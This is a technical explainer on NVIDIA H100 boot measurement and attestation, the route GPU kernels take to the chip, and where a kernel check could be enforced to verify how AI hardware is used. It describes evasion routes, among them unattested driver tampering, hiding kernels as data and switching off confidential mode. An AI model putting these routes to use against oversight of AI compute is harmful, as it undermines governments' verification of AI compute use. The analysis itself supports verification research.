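# Checking What Runs on an AI Chip: Runtime-Loaded GPU Kernels and the Limits of Boot Measurement

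## What does an AI chip check when it starts, and what arrives afterwards?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw images on a screen. Neural networks need the same kind of bulk arithmetic, so AI companies now train and run their large models on GPUs or similar chips. Engineers call all of these chips accelerators.

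A GPU never works alone. It sits in a server next to an ordinary processor (a CPU) that has its own memory, and this computer is the GPU's host. A program on the host decides what to calculate, copies the data into the GPU's memory and then starts small programs on the GPU. Those small programs are kernels. One kernel might multiply two large tables of numbers. Training a language model amounts to launching such kernels again and again, often for weeks. (The core of an operating system such as Linux is also a "kernel". It has nothing to do with GPU kernels, and its full name, operating-system kernel, keeps the two apart.)

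Firmware is software too, but it comes from the chip's manufacturer and does no AI work. On the NVIDIA H100, a Hopper-generation data-centre GPU, the firmware runs on several small management processors, separate from the many cores that do arithmetic. It starts the chip, allocates memory and handles encryption keys.

An H100 strictly checks its firmware when it starts, and can then prove to a remote party which firmware it is running. The host loads kernels afterwards, and none of the start-up checks apply to them. This limit matters to anyone who wants to learn from the chip itself what it has been computing.

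### Hashes, signatures and two ways to start a machine

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 48 bytes for SHA-384, the function NVIDIA uses for GPU attestation. Changing even one bit of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A hash therefore identifies the exact file, but it does not show who wrote the file or whether it is safe to run.

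A digital signature links a file to a person or company. The owner of a secret key computes a signature over the file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the owner approved that exact file. A company can still sign a faulty program, and the signature will be valid. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain company or device. Certificates usually form a chain that ends in a root certificate, which the person checking already trusts.

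Secure boot uses signatures. Each stage of the start-up checks the signature on the next stage before running it, and if a check fails, the start-up stops there. Measured boot uses hashes and stops nothing. Each stage hashes the next one and stores the result, the measurement, in a register that later software cannot simply overwrite. The usual rule is that software may only "extend" the register:

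new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement)

The final value then depends on every item and the order in which they were added, so software that loads late cannot erase the traces of what loaded earlier. Secure boot and measurement catch different problems. An old firmware version with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature and will pass secure boot unless the vendor has revoked it, but its hash will differ from the current version's.

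In attestation, a device reports its measurements to a verifier. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number, and the device returns its measurements together with that number, signed with a key that only this device holds. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old response.

NVIDIA added these features in steps. The Turing and Ampere generations introduced encrypted firmware and firmware revocation, and Hopper introduced measured boot, according to NVIDIA's announcement of the feature. The purpose was confidential computing, in which a customer rents a machine in someone else's data centre and the hardware keeps the customer's code and data hidden from the owner. The customer works inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts. The GPU is outside that protected zone, and the customer has to attest it before letting it in. According to Red Hat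 (2026), Rubin is the third generation to support confidential computing, after Hopper and Blackwell.

### The start-up of an H100, in order

NVIDIA has never published a full specification of the boot sequence. Most of what outsiders know comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the sequence from patents, NVIDIA's open-source driver code and traffic they intercepted on a working H100. They also used a forum reply in which an NVIDIA engineer gives the order of the steps (*Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*).

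The first link is the external root of trust, a separate chip on the circuit board. On Hopper boards it is a Microchip CEC1736. It controls the flash memory that stores the board's firmware, and it checks the firmware of the next processor. The engineer's list marks it "if present", and not every card has one. Ampere boards used the CEC1712 for this job, and during a severe shortage of that chip, NVIDIA offered the A100 80GB and five other Ampere cards in variants without it. NVIDIA told customers that the root of trust inside the GPU should be enough for most of them.

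The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU, comes next. It first runs code from read-only memory, which nobody can alter after manufacture. That code checks the signature on the FSP's firmware, even if the external chip has already checked it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power and runs independently of the host's CPU. It has finished by the time the host loads its driver.

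The driver, the software on the host that controls the GPU, takes part from this point. The GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the chip's resources, needs two pieces of firmware that ship with the driver. The small one is the "first mutable code" and the large one is the resource manager. The driver copies them into unprotected host memory, then sends the FSP a message containing the small piece's memory address, a SHA-384 hash, a public key and an RSA signature. The FSP fetches the code, verifies the signature and starts it. The small piece then copies the resource manager into GPU memory, verifies it and launches it. So a good part of the H100's firmware comes from the host at every start, through memory that an attacker might control. This is tolerable because NVIDIA signs the firmware, so the host can withhold it but cannot substitute its own.

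The last link is SEC2, a security processor that sets up the protected region of GPU memory and verifies or decrypts what the confidential virtual machine sends. According to the NVIDIA engineer, the GSP starts SEC2, but Gu and colleagues could not confirm the details because the handover happens inside the chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives the company's general rule, which covers SEC2's firmware. During boot the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and hardware prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

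The order varies between chip generations. On Ampere chips, SEC2 came first and started the GSP. Sources disagree about Blackwell. In the Linux kernel documentation, SEC2 has no part in starting the GSP, but Gu and colleagues read the driver code as allowing the GSP to be started through SEC2 from Blackwell onwards. In both accounts, each stage verifies the next.

### The attestation report

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret into fuses on each GPU. At start-up, the chip combines this secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive the attestation key that will sign the report. If the chip starts with different code at this stage, it derives a different key. The attestation key's certificate also contains an identifier for the firmware, which a verifier checks against the report. Four more certificates sit above this one in the chain, ending with NVIDIA's root.

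The evidence conflicts on which processor does the signing. Gu and colleagues found signs in NVIDIA's patents that it is SEC2, while the engineer on the forum placed the signing in a partition of the GSP. An NVIDIA conference talk had named the FSP. Gu and colleagues think the choice between the FSP and SEC2 doesn't affect security, because a user has to trust both anyway.

The attestation report has 64 measurement records. Each holds a code for the type of measurement, a size, and a hash of a component or setting. Each hash is 48 bytes, so the hashes for the whole chip total about three kilobytes. Another block of data gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware in the board's flash memory.

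A verifier then works through these steps:

1. It checks the chain of certificates against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
2. It checks the signature on the report and the random number in it.
3. It reads the two version numbers and downloads two matching reference files from NVIDIA, one for the driver release and one for the VBIOS. NVIDIA signs these files, whose formal name is reference integrity manifests.
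4. It compares each measurement with the values that the reference files allow. One mismatch is enough for it to conclude that the GPU is not in the expected state.

If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to "ready". In Nertney and Mandakolathur's account, the first program using CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, comes after this.

A match shows that NVIDIA expected this state, but an outsider cannot tell from it what the state consists of, because the sample file in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* labels its entries "Measurement_0", "Measurement_1" and so on without explaining what each one covers. The verifier also depends on NVIDIA for every expected value, even when it runs inside the customer's own virtual machine. A mismatch can have a harmless cause. Some Hopper GPUs disable a faulty memory channel by blowing a fuse, which changes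 the measurements, and NVIDIA warned that drivers older than r550.127.05 would not recognise the repair, so attestation could fail.

Until recently, GPU attestation required a confidential virtual machine. The documentation for version 1.0.0 of NVIDIA's attestation software, released in January 2026, lists a GPU connected to one as a prerequisite. Version 1.1.1, released the following month, has a separate entry for "general GPU attestation (non-CC)", where CC stands for confidential computing. More machines could therefore produce an attestation report, though the measurements still concern the GPU's own state.

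### What the "driver" measurement covers

The report does not attest to the driver, though it is easy to assume it does because one of the two reference files is the driver file and the verifier's output includes a driver version. A developer studying the H100's attestation made the same assumption and learned by accident that it was wrong.

For an unrelated purpose, the developer had compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's driver module, the part of the driver that runs inside the host's operating-system kernel. Verification still passed, though the hashes should have stopped matching. The developer described this on NVIDIA's forum under the title *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, and the reply was, "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." The GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, along with the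 VBIOS and the fuses. The driver's code stays on the host and never passes through the GPU's measuring hardware.

This is one developer's test, and the post does not describe the modification. But the reply confirms the result, which also fits NVIDIA's published list of measured components. The relevant entry is "Driver UCodes", meaning microcode that the driver supplies and the GPU executes. Work by Gu and colleagues also supports the result, since they added their own monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source driver and kept using the GPU in confidential mode.

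The gap matters because the driver negotiates the shared secret from which the GPU and the virtual machine derive all their encryption keys. A tampered driver would hold those keys, and every application also reaches the chip through the driver. The developer concluded that the host has to attest the driver through the CPU's measurement of the virtual machine, which is a separate mechanism with its own difficulties.

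### Other accelerators

AMD and Intel matter to the H100 mainly as CPU makers, because NVIDIA's confidential computing needs a processor with AMD's SEV or Intel's TDX, the features that protect and attest a virtual machine on the host. Intel also runs a service that verifies NVIDIA GPUs, as NVIDIA does. Public accounts of AMD's and Google's AI accelerators as detailed as the one for the H100 are hard to find, so it is unclear what those chips measure internally. Gu and colleagues mention research designs for confidential computing on other accelerators, such as IPUs (chips made by the British firm Graphcore), where researchers had more freedom to change the hardware than anyone outside NVIDIA has with its GPUs.

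NVIDIA documents some of its other products more fully. *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* has a table that explains the ConnectX-8 network card's measurements index by index; record 1, for instance, holds a version number. Several components in the switch system of NVIDIA's GB200 racks attest separately, and NVIDIA documents where each keeps its signing key. Nothing in the technique requires the labels in the GPU files to go unexplained, so leaving them that way is a choice about documentation.

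### What no record covers

NVIDIA's list of measured components has six entries: hardware configuration, firmware and VBIOS, the state of the hardware after initialisation, "runtime / dynamic states", driver microcode, and a signed block of proprietary data. NVIDIA describes the "runtime / dynamic states" as states and configurations of the GPU, which suggests that they don't include running programs. NVIDIA also generates the reference values when it builds a driver or a VBIOS. They can't include the hash of a kernel that a customer writes afterwards, so a verifier would have nothing to compare that kernel with.

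Several things that make up an AI workload therefore leave no trace in the report:

- the CUDA libraries, which include NVIDIA's own ready-made kernels for common operations
- the kernels themselves, whether they come from NVIDIA, from a framework such as PyTorch or from the customer
- the model code on the host, which determines the order in which kernels run and how often
- the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts
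- the data that goes in and the results that come out

The verifier's output has the same limits. The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items for each GPU, including the hardware model, the driver version, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled. A developer asked on the forum, in *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, whether the report could also cover the process, container or model running at a given time, but none of the published claims identifies a program.

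Confidential mode protects kernels on their way to the chip but does not check what they compute. The virtual machine encrypts a kernel before it crosses the connection between host and GPU, and the GPU's copy engine decrypts it and would detect any alteration in transit. SEC2 can also verify that launch commands carry a valid authentication code made with a session key. These measures establish that the kernel came unchanged from whoever holds the keys, namely the driver in the virtual machine. A kernel for training a banned model would pass as easily as one for weather simulation. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at NVIDIA, points out that the GPU runtime on the host also makes no attempt to verify that the kernel it launches is the one the application intended.

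Measuring only what loads at boot is reasonable for a cloud customer, who wrote or chose the kernels and wants assurance about the chip and the cloud provider. Gu and colleagues explain that the design assumes an adversary may control the host's operating system and have physical access to the machine, while the customer's virtual machine is trusted and has full authority to configure the GPU.

Governments and researchers have begun to want the same hardware to help verify commitments about how it is used. If states agreed to limit the size of training runs, or if a developer promised to use a cluster only for serving an existing model, an inspector would want evidence from the chips that the commitment was being kept. The customer, who writes the kernels and controls the driver, would then be the party under suspicion. Confidential computing makes the inspector's job harder in one respect,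 because it hides the customer's code and data from the data-centre operator, who might otherwise have been a witness.

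## How does a program reach an NVIDIA GPU?

By the time a customer's first kernel arrives, the firmware checks are over. The kernel comes through several layers of software on the host, and a single matrix multiplication passes through most of them. In PyTorch, an open-source Python framework that many AI researchers use to write their models, the line is:

C = A @ B

A and B are tables of numbers that the program has already copied into GPU memory. Each number in C is a sum of products:

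c[i, j] = a[i, 1] × b[1, j] + a[i, 2] × b[2, j] + …

No entry of C depends on any other, so thousands of threads can compute entries at the same time. If both tables have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, computing C takes about 69 billion multiplications.

The line contains no GPU code. PyTorch looks up where the tables are and which number format they use, and for a GPU it normally calls cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of ready-made kernels for this kind of arithmetic. cuBLAS selects a kernel that suits the sizes of the tables and launches it. NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code of cuBLAS, and a call can do more than the function's name suggests. *Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets several users share one GPU safely, which required finding every operation that reaches the chip. It reports that a single call to a cuBLAS function that searches a list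 for its largest entry also allocated GPU memory, copied data and launched a kernel. It also reports 4,115 kernels in the version of cuBLAS used and 27,987 in PyTorch. The kernel that multiplies A by B is therefore usually on the host's disk before anyone writes the Python line.

### From source code to a fat binary

The source of that kernel is secret, but the same NVIDIA tools are available to everyone. In *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel*, Finn follows a much simpler kernel through them, one that adds two lists of 1,048,576 numbers on an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU. The H100 has a different number of cores, but kernels reach it by the same general route.

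Finn wrote the kernel in CUDA C++, which is ordinary C++ with some additions for GPU code. The program that compiles it, nvcc, runs several other compilers. It separates the host code from the GPU code and sends the host code to a normal C++ compiler. The GPU code goes to a compiler called cicc, which produces PTX (Parallel Thread Execution). PTX is readable text made up of simple instructions for an imaginary GPU with an unlimited number of registers, the small slots where a processor keeps the values it is working on. NVIDIA publishes the full PTX instruction set, so people can write PTX by hand and other compilers can generate it.

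GPUs can't run PTX directly, so another NVIDIA program, ptxas, translates it into SASS, the machine code of one particular family of GPUs. In Finn's kernel, computing each memory address took three PTX instructions, which ptxas reduced to at most one SASS instruction. About ten virtual registers became seven real ones. The SASS instructions also contain timing information, such as how many clock cycles the chip should wait before issuing the next instruction. NVIDIA's disassembler hides these bits by default, and outsiders learned what they know about their layout by experimenting on the chips.

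SASS is stored in a file called a cubin, short for CUDA binary. Every NVIDIA GPU has a version number called its compute capability, which is 8.9 for the RTX 4090 and 9.0 for the H100. According to NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing*, a cubin runs only on chips with the same major number and an equal or higher minor number, so a cubin for 8.6 will run on an 8.9 chip but fail on an 8.0 or a 9.0 chip. PTX is more flexible, because the driver can compile it for any chip with an equal or higher compute capability, including chips newer than the program.

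Developers usually want one file that works everywhere, so nvcc bundles several versions of the same kernel into a container called a fat binary. NVIDIA's example holds cubins for 7.0, 8.0 and 8.6, plus PTX for 7.0. An H100 can't run any of those cubins, but it can run the PTX after compilation. In the same way, a program built for a Turing GPU in 2018 can run on a Blackwell GPU in 2025.

The fat binary is stored inside the finished program or library on the host, where anyone with the file can read it. A tool described in NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities* extracts the PTX text and converts the SASS into readable instructions. Pavlidakis and colleagues used it to extract the PTX from closed-source libraries, including cuBLAS.

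### How the driver picks a version and loads it

Before a CUDA program's main function starts, code that the compiler inserted registers the fat binary with the CUDA runtime, a library on the host, and records which host function corresponds to which kernel. When the program launches a kernel, the runtime looks up the kernel's name and passes the request to the user-mode driver. This driver is a library that runs inside the customer's program, whereas the kernel-mode driver runs in the host's operating-system kernel.

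The user-mode driver then chooses a version of the kernel. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Disabling driver code cache and minimize disk activity?*, it first searches the fat binary for SASS that matches the GPU. If it finds none, it looks for suitable PTX and compiles that into SASS, which is called just-in-time (JIT) compilation. If there is no usable PTX either, it returns an error.

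JIT compilation happens on the host's CPU and takes time, so the driver saves the results. NVIDIA's *CUDA Environment Variables* gives the default location on Linux as a hidden folder in the user's home directory, and on a server this folder can grow to one gibibyte. The customer can move the folder, and can also set a variable that makes the driver ignore every cubin in a program and compile the PTX instead.

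The PTX does not determine the machine code on its own. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Understanding code optimization resulting from the --gpu-architecture, --gpu-code and --generate-code flags*, the JIT compiler may not match the one that developers use to compile ahead of time, and it varies between drivers. A driver update can therefore change a kernel's SASS, and the hash of that SASS, even when nobody has edited the kernel.

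Next, the driver reserves a block of GPU memory and copies the SASS into it. Since CUDA 12.2, the driver by default does this only when the program first launches the kernel. Earlier versions loaded everything at the start. The SASS then stays in GPU memory, so later launches of the same kernel don't need another copy.

### The launch

A CPU starts a function by jumping to its address. The host can't do that with a GPU, which is on the other side of a PCIe connection (the standard link between a computer and its expansion cards). The driver writes commands to a queue, and the GPU collects them. Finn's account of the queue on an RTX 4090 goes like this:

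1. The user-mode driver writes commands into the pushbuffer, a region of host memory. Each command consists of the address of a control register in the GPU and a value to put there.
2. The driver adds an entry to a second structure, the GPFIFO. This is a circular list whose entries point to stretches of the pushbuffer.
3. It moves a marker that shows how far it has filled the list.
4. It writes a short token to the doorbell, a GPU register that the driver can reach directly from inside the customer's program. The token identifies the queue with new work.
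5. The GPU's host engine, the circuitry that handles its connection to the host, reads the marker, follows the new entry and fetches the commands.

The commands contain a data structure called the QMD, for queue metadata, which describes the launch. It holds the address of the SASS in GPU memory and the address of the kernel's arguments, the inputs the host passes to the kernel. For C = A @ B, the arguments would include the locations of the three tables. The QMD also gives the number of registers each thread needs and the number of threads to start. CUDA groups threads into blocks, so the QMD gives the thread count as a number of blocks and a number of threads per block.

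These launch parameters are part of the computation. In Finn's kernel, each thread works out which pair of numbers to add:

position = block number × threads per block + thread number within the block

Finn launched 4,096 blocks of 256 threads, one thread for each of the 1,048,576 positions. With 2,048 blocks, the same machine code would add only the first half of the lists. Lindenmeier and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a kernel multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers and uses the number of threads per block to decide how many steps each thread takes and where it reads. Someone who changes that number silently changes the answer, even though the kernel still follows only paths that its code allows. The arguments matter too, since the same multiplication kernel can work on a weather model or a language model depending on which addresses it receives.

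The host engine passes the QMD to the compute work distributor, which hands out blocks to the GPU's main computing units, called streaming multiprocessors. The RTX 4090 has 128 of them. Each can hold at most 1,536 threads, or six of Finn's blocks, so at most 768 of the 4,096 blocks are on the chip at any moment and the rest wait. Within a multiprocessor, threads run in groups of 32 called warps. The multiprocessor fetches SASS instructions from GPU memory through a small cache and issues each one to a whole warp.

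The launch function returns as soon as the driver has rung the doorbell. PyTorch then goes on to the next Python line, often queuing many more kernels before the first has finished. The host has to wait only when the program needs a result back, for example to print it. Pavlidakis and colleagues used up to 142 million launches to train small networks on simple images, and billions to train larger ones, though nearly all of those launches repeat kernels that are already in GPU memory.

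### Kernels that appear while the program runs

NVIDIA compiled the kernel for C = A @ B in advance, but many other kernels are created while the program is running. This is possible because the driver accepts new code at any time. A program can pass PTX or a compiled cubin to the driver function cuModuleLoadData and immediately launch the kernels in that code. The function does not require a signature.

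If the program supplies PTX, the driver compiles it as described above. The program can also compile the PTX itself with the library in NVIDIA's *PTX Compiler APIs*, which lets it control the compiler's settings and where it stores the result. The driver then receives machine code, and the PTX may never leave the program. Another NVIDIA library, NVRTC, starts one stage earlier by compiling CUDA C++ source code from a text string while the program is running. A program can therefore assemble a kernel's source from pieces and run the result seconds later.

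Most AI researchers would not write CUDA C++. OpenAI's Triton language lets them write kernels in a form of Python, and its compiler turns these into PTX and then into machine code when the program first uses them. PyTorch also uses Triton through its torch.compile function, which records a model's operations and generates new kernels that combine several of them. Suppose the lines after C = A @ B add a number to every entry in C and then replace negative entries with zero. Ordinary PyTorch launches a separate kernel for each step. With torch.compile, the multiplication usually still goes to cuBLAS, but a single Triton kernel, generated on the customer's machine, handles the other two steps. In "max-autotune" mode, torch.compile also generates kernels for the multiplication, times them and keeps the fastest. The exact kernels can then depend on the customer's PyTorch version and GPU, and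 on the sizes of the tables.

Some tools work on machine code directly. NVBit, developed by NVIDIA researchers, inserts instructions into compiled SASS as a program loads it. Lindenmeier and colleagues used it to monitor kernels whose source code they didn't have. Outsiders have also written assemblers, such as maxas for the Maxwell generation, that produce SASS without NVIDIA's tools. A few independent compilers do the same for newer chips.

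New code can get onto the chip without passing through the driver's loading functions. A CPU normally marks each region of memory as data or code and refuses to run data. NVIDIA GPUs don't mark their memory this way, as Lindenmeier and colleagues point out, so the chip can run instructions from a region that the program reserved for data. An attacker who exploits a bug in a kernel can use this to inject code. A customer who wanted to hide a kernel could presumably do the same by copying SASS to the GPU as if it were a table of numbers and having a harmless-looking kernel jump to it.

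### Which processors handle the code, and which software is open

The host's CPU does all the compiling and code selection, so PTX and SASS both pass through its memory in readable form. On the GPU, the copy engine (the unit that moves data in and out of GPU memory) moves the SASS as plain bytes. The host engine and the work distributor read the kernel's address and the launch parameters, and the streaming multiprocessors run the instructions.

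The GSP, the management processor that the start-up sequence checks carefully, is not on this route. According to Gu and colleagues, it communicates only with the kernel-mode driver. That driver also has little role in individual launches. It is involved when a program sets up its connection to the GPU, creates a command queue, collects encryption keys or releases memory. After setup, the user-mode driver can fill the queue and ring the doorbell by itself.

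The process is hard to study or modify because the parts NVIDIA has opened are mostly not the parts that handle GPU kernels. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel-mode driver and a companion module that manages memory shared between CPU and GPU. PyTorch and Triton are also open source. The user-mode driver, the CUDA runtime, cuBLAS and the firmware on the GPU's management processors are closed. NVIDIA describes the compilers and assembler that process GPU code as proprietary, though the PTX instruction set is public.

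Researchers work around the closed parts by observing their inputs and outputs. Finn had to infer which command delivers the QMD, because NVIDIA doesn't publish the driver that sends it. Pavlidakis and colleagues replaced the runtime and driver libraries with versions that forward each call to a separate process, and found an undocumented function that returns tables of further functions. The PyTorch and Caffe frameworks used about seven of these tables, containing more than 90 functions, and the team had to write replacements for those functions too.

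### What confidential mode changes

In ordinary operation, kernels, arguments and commands cross the PCIe connection unencrypted, and a host administrator can read GPU memory. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host from the protected part of GPU memory, and the CPU blocks the GPU from the private memory of the customer's virtual machine. Anything that travels between the GPU and the virtual machine has to go through an untrusted area of host memory that both can access.

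The driver therefore encrypts a kernel before it leaves the virtual machine. Yang, Sonji and Jog describe the steps on an H100 in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*. The CPU encrypts the data in private memory with AES-GCM, which also adds a tag for detecting changes, and copies the result to the shared area. The GPU fetches it, decrypts it and stores it in its own memory. Gu and colleagues found that each of the H100's eight logical copy engines has four keys, one for each transfer direction at each of two privilege levels, and a counter that changes with every message prevents anyone from replaying an old one.

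It is harder to establish how launch commands are protected. Gu and colleagues substituted their own copy of an encryption library and saw the user-mode driver collect keys for both the copy engines and SEC2, the GPU's security processor. They could not see what the driver did with the SEC2 keys. In what they call "reasoned speculation", they say the driver probably encrypts the arguments and the QMD, and SEC2 or a similar unit probably fetches, checks and decrypts them just before the launch.

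They have firmer evidence from the open memory-management module, which also has to send commands to the GPU securely. The module first sends SEC2 a set of commands with an authentication code, a short value that only a holder of the right key can compute. SEC2 checks the code and uses the commands to set up 16 queues in protected memory. Later commands arrive encrypted, and a copy engine decrypts them into protected memory, where the GPU runs them. The one weak point the researchers found is that SEC2's queue markers are unprotected in shared memory, so a hostile host could steer SEC2 towards commands of the host's choosing, though SEC2 should still reject any without a valid code. The user-mode driver may well launch kernels in a similar way.

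Yang and colleagues tested an H100 and found that confidential mode made memory copies take 5.8 times as long on average and kernel launches 1.42 times as long. Kernels that did not share memory with the CPU took only 0.48% longer to run after launch, because the GPU computes on decrypted data.

A valid tag or authentication code proves only that a kernel came unaltered from the virtual machine, not that anyone approved it. A kernel from cuBLAS gets the same treatment as one that Triton generated a second earlier or one that malware inserted. An inspector couldn't use the tag as evidence later, because the GPU and the virtual machine hold the same key and either could have produced it. The tags also cover only what crosses the connection, so code that one kernel writes into GPU memory for another to run never gets a tag.

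The table below follows C = A @ B through the whole process. "Customer" means whoever controls the virtual machine or host that the program runs on.

| Step | File or data structure | What handles it | What is visible there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python line | Python source file | PyTorch, on the CPU | Order of operations, sizes and number formats of the tables | Customer |
| Library call | cuBLAS library file | cuBLAS, on the CPU | The function and its inputs; the rules for choosing a kernel are in closed code | NVIDIA writes the library; the customer installs it |
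| Compilation | PTX, then SASS in a cubin | nvcc's compilers, Triton or the driver, on a CPU | The complete kernel, in readable form | Whoever compiles it: NVIDIA for cuBLAS, the customer for generated kernels |
| Choice of version | Fat binary, or the driver's saved JIT results | User-mode driver, on the CPU | The exact SASS for this GPU | NVIDIA writes the driver; the customer runs it and can change its settings |
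| Copy to the GPU | SASS in GPU memory | Copy engine | Bytes and their destination; only encrypted bytes on the connection in confidential mode | The customer's program, through the driver |
| Preparing the launch | QMD, arguments and pushbuffer | User-mode driver, on the CPU | Thread counts, address of the kernel, addresses of the tables | The customer's program, through the driver |
| Submission | GPFIFO and doorbell | Host engine, probably with SEC2 in confidential mode | Commands and launch parameters, but only the address of the SASS | NVIDIA designs the hardware; the customer fills the queue |
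| Execution | SASS in the instruction caches | Streaming multiprocessors | Every instruction and the data it works on | NVIDIA designs the hardware; the kernel's author chooses the instructions |

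## Where could the chip check a program before running it?

NVIDIA's GPUs already refuse firmware without a valid signature, and NVIDIA could in principle require signatures on kernels too. The hard part is finding a suitable place for the check. Host software handles every kernel in full, but the customer controls it. Most of the chip's circuits, which the customer can't alter, handle only part of what a check would need.

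How much this matters depends on the owner, meaning whoever controls the machine that runs the driver. A cooperating owner wants the check to work. For example, a company worried about malware might want its servers to run only kernels its engineers have reviewed. Lindenmeier and colleagues designed their monitoring system for such a case, a robot whose maker trusts the operating system, the drivers and CUDA but fears that an attacker will take over the application running on top of them.

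An adversarial owner, such as a state that intends to cheat on an agreement to limit its training runs, wants to run a kernel that the check would stop, or to hide that the kernel ran. This owner can replace any software on the host, reinstall old firmware and reset the GPU, so a check on the host works only if the owner cooperates. A cloud company that wants to check what its customers run has the same problem. The company owns the hardware, but the driver is inside the customer's virtual machine, where the customer can change it.

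### The CUDA library and the driver

The simplest place for a check is the CUDA software on the host, meaning the runtime and the user-mode driver. It has the PTX, the SASS and the launch parameters, and it can determine which line of the host program requested the launch, information that no part of the GPU has. Lindenmeier and colleagues show why this information is useful using the example of a robot that carries several AI models. An attacker makes the robot launch a model intended for a different task, which outputs "no obstacle" for most images. Both models consist of approved code, so a list of approved hashes would not reveal the swap. The researchers' solution is to give each launch point in the program a rule specifying which kernels may start there and which thread counts they may use.

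NVIDIA could add such a check in an ordinary software release, and it would work on GPUs already in use. But an adversarial owner could remove it just as easily. Pavlidakis and colleagues wrote replacement libraries, and the GPU accepted launches from them because nothing in the chip tests whether a launch came from NVIDIA's own libraries.

The kernel-mode driver is harder to tamper with, because changing it requires administrator rights. A check there would protect a cooperating owner against ordinary users and much malware. But the driver is poorly placed to check kernels at present, because the user-mode driver loads and launches them without it, as Gu and colleagues found. NVIDIA could require the user-mode driver to submit each new kernel to the kernel-mode driver first. Even then, a program could copy machine code to the GPU as ordinary data, because the copy engine doesn't distinguish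 between the two.

An adversarial owner has administrator rights and can delete the check from the driver's published source code, then compile a new version. GPU attestation would not reveal the change.

### GSP firmware and SEC2

The GSP runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so an owner can't edit the firmware to remove a check. NVIDIA could also add the check to H100s it has already sold, because this firmware ships with the driver, which Gu and colleagues say makes it easy to update.

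However, kernels don't pass through the GSP. It receives management requests from the kernel-mode driver, and Gu and colleagues extracted the codes for 1,588 types of these requests from NVIDIA's software development kit. For the GSP to check new kernels, NVIDIA would have to send them there too. In confidential mode, the GSP already decrypts small amounts of data and writes them into protected GPU memory. The researchers recorded 4,394 of these transfers, in both directions, during the life of one virtual machine, and timed sizes up to 4,096 bytes. At that size, a 200 KB kernel would need about 50 transfers. It would make more sense for the copy engine to deliver the kernel and for the GSP to hash it in GPU memory.

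With either method, an adversarial owner could copy a kernel into ordinary data memory and never submit it to the GSP. The check would be binding only if the chip also prevented its cores from running code that the GSP had not approved.

SEC2 is closer to the kernel launch. It accepts commands directly from the user-mode driver and rejects any without a valid authentication code. To erase GPU memory in confidential mode, for example, the kernel-mode driver divides a large block into chunks and authenticates the erase command for each. SEC2 checks each command's authentication code before wiping the chunk. SEC2 probably also handles each kernel's arguments and launch parameters in confidential mode. If so, it could read the kernel's address from them and inspect the code at that address in GPU memory.

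The existing authentication codes would not be enough, because the customer's virtual machine holds the key that produces them. SEC2 would need to compare the kernel with a list that the customer can't change, or verify a signature made with a key the customer doesn't hold. A firmware update might add this check to existing chips, but NVIDIA has not published how much memory or processing time SEC2 has to spare.

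Confidential mode is also optional. Outside it, the user-mode driver submits launches directly to the host engine, so an owner could avoid SEC2 by turning the mode off. According to Gu and colleagues, the setting can be stored in a memory chip attached to the GPU, and a change takes effect at the next reset. SEC2 could constrain an adversarial owner only if the GPU refused to run kernels outside confidential mode.

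Confidential mode does show that NVIDIA can build restrictions the host can't lift while the chip is running. It switches on a firewall that hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues read all the roughly 4.2 million register positions that an H100 presents to the host. Turning on the firewall cut the share that returned a non-zero value from 7.94% to about 0.02%, or 1,042 positions.

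### The launch hardware and the compute cores

The chip could check a program in the host engine or the compute work distributor, because every launch passes through both, whether or not the GPU is in confidential mode. An owner can't rewrite these circuits or launch a kernel without them. They receive the address of the kernel's machine code (SASS), the thread counts and the address of the arguments. A check here could compare the code's address with a short table of approved memory regions, which should be fast enough to do at every launch.

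The launch data doesn't include the kernel's code, so another processor would have to inspect the code first and fill in the table. The check would also cover only the kernel's starting address, and a running kernel can jump to other addresses.

NVIDIA probably could not add this check to existing chips. Some units in the GPU run microcode that the driver supplies, but NVIDIA does not document whether the launch hardware is one of them. Gu and colleagues mention Graviton, a 2018 design that changed the GPU's command processor to add security functions. Its developers could test it only by emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is closed.

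The last possible place is the instruction fetch, when each streaming multiprocessor reads its next instructions. A check here would cover every instruction that runs, but it would have to be extremely simple. If each of the RTX 4090's 128 multiprocessors fetched one 16-byte instruction per clock cycle, at about 2.5 billion cycles a second, together they would read about 5 terabytes a second, too much for any practical hash unit. The hardware could instead test a single bit that marks a region of memory as code, as CPUs already do. Firmware can't add this test to a GPU that has no circuit for it.

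| Place | Information available | Who could disable the check | Could existing chips gain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
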